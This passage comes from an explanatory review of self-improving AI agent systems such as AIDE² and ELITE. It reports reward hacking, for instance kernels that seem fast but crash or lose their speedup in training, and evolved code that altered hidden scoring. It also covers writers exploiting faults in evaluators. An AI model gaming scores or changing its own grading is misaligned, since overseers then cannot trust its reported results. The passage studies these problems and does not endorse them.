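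The approach removes one opportunity for reward hacking, because a copy gains nothing by exploiting a benchmark during evolution. It creates another, because code that merely looks useful to the model can survive. When the researchers instead tested all seven copies on 30 Pro tasks in each round and kept the best one, the final agent solved 91.7 per cent of the Pro tasks, six points more than ELITE. It did worse than ELITE on the other two benchmarks, scoring 70.0 and 62.0 per cent. The researchers ran this variant only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

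### A hidden grade and less reward hacking

A self-improving system can also keep using task scores if its agents cannot see the ones used to grade them. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents AIDE², a system built on this principle. It evolves agents that improve code against a measurable target, such as the accuracy of a trained model. While working on a task, an agent sees a public score for each attempt. It then submits one solution, which the system scores on private data. The agent's grade is its average private score.

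An outer agent reads the earlier versions and their grades, then rewrites the best one. The rewrite replaces that version only if its grade is higher. Every version has the same budget for each task, so a rewrite cannot get a higher grade just by using more resources.

In an eight-day run, the system accepted seven of 99 rewrites, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that people had developed over two years scored 0.749. That human-designed agent also did all the rewriting in this run, so the evolving agents did not edit themselves. Later, an evolved agent did the rewriting in three runs, which ended with an average grade of 0.780, compared with 0.782 for three runs with the human-designed agent. The researchers consider this comparison inconclusive.

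The researchers then measured reward hacking on a kind of task that had not been used in selection. They took the tasks from KernelBench, which Zhao and colleagues had also used, and again showed the agents only how fast each small program, or kernel, ran by itself. They counted a case as reward hacking if the kernel by itself was more than 1.02 times as fast as the original but then crashed in training or kept less than half of its speedup. There were 38 pairings of a kernel with a type of network.

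| Agent | Pairings with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Initial agent | 55% |
| Version 47 | 39% |
| Version 85, the last accepted | 32% |
| Human-designed agent | 39% |

Selecting agents for higher scores could reduce cheating because the selection used a private score that the agents could not see. Suppose one agent's solutions gain 10 points on the public score and 2 on the private one, while another's gain 6 and 5. Selection on the private score keeps the second agent, even though the first gains more on the public score. Over many rewrites, habits that raise only the public score tend to disappear. Srikanth and colleagues report that about a quarter of the rewrites they graded and rejected had beaten the current best agent on the public score.

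This explanation is plausible, but the data do not confirm it. The researchers say they cannot tell which rewrites caused the fall. One candidate is an instruction, added during evolution, that reminds the model of the private data and tells it to prefer solutions that generalize. Another is a rule that penalizes suspiciously high scores, but when the researchers replayed it on earlier runs, it never changed which solution the agent chose. They also did not run a comparison with selection on the public score, which would have tested the explanation directly.

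The numbers are also small, at about 21, 15 and 12 of the 38 pairings, so the final agent beat the human-designed one by only three. A kernel that is no faster by itself cannot count as a hack, so the rate could fall because an agent produced fewer apparent speedups, without producing any more real ones.

The agents had some influence over the hidden grade. One task had a faulty scoring script that crashed on every test case if a single case failed, and the final agent contained a small patch that prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues present the patch as a repair, and it seems to have made the grading more accurate. But code written during evolution had also changed how the hidden scoring behaved, probably to the agent's advantage. The same access could have allowed a harmful change.

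### Whether these agents choose their own objectives

In each system, the agents decide a great deal, but people fixed the standard that decides what survives.

| System | What changes | What selects | What people fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's own harness | Scores on coding tests | The tests, and the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | The agents, their evaluators and the agent that edits them | Software tests and the current evaluator | The anchor, the rule for replacing evaluators and the penalty for fooling them |
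| ELITE | The agent's own harness | Fixed checks and a language model's reading of the code | The checks and the instructions that describe an improvement |
| AIDE² | The harness of a research agent | Average score on private data | The tasks, the private data, the budget and the rule for accepting a rewrite |

The claim that these agents choose their own objectives is strongest for short-term goals. Nobody told an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine to improve its editing tool, or one in ELITE to report failed commands. The agents found these weaknesses and decided to work on them. But they did so to get better at coding, a goal people had set.

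The Red Queen Gödel Machine comes closer to setting its own objectives, because its evaluators change what counts as success. A prover in a later epoch has to satisfy a rubric that no person wrote and that did not exist when the search began. But like the reward of Singh and colleagues' worm hunter, the rubric lasts only while it serves a criterion that someone else supplied. Here, that criterion is agreement with human grades.

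This also separates the system from a population that grades its own work. An evaluator cannot keep its place by giving high marks, because its place depends on its accuracy on the anchor. But the anchor tests only the evaluators, and the success of writers and provers depends entirely on the current evaluator. If a writer exploits a fault in the reviewer that the labelled papers do not reveal, its score will rise, and the system has no independent measure of the writer's papers that would show the mistake.
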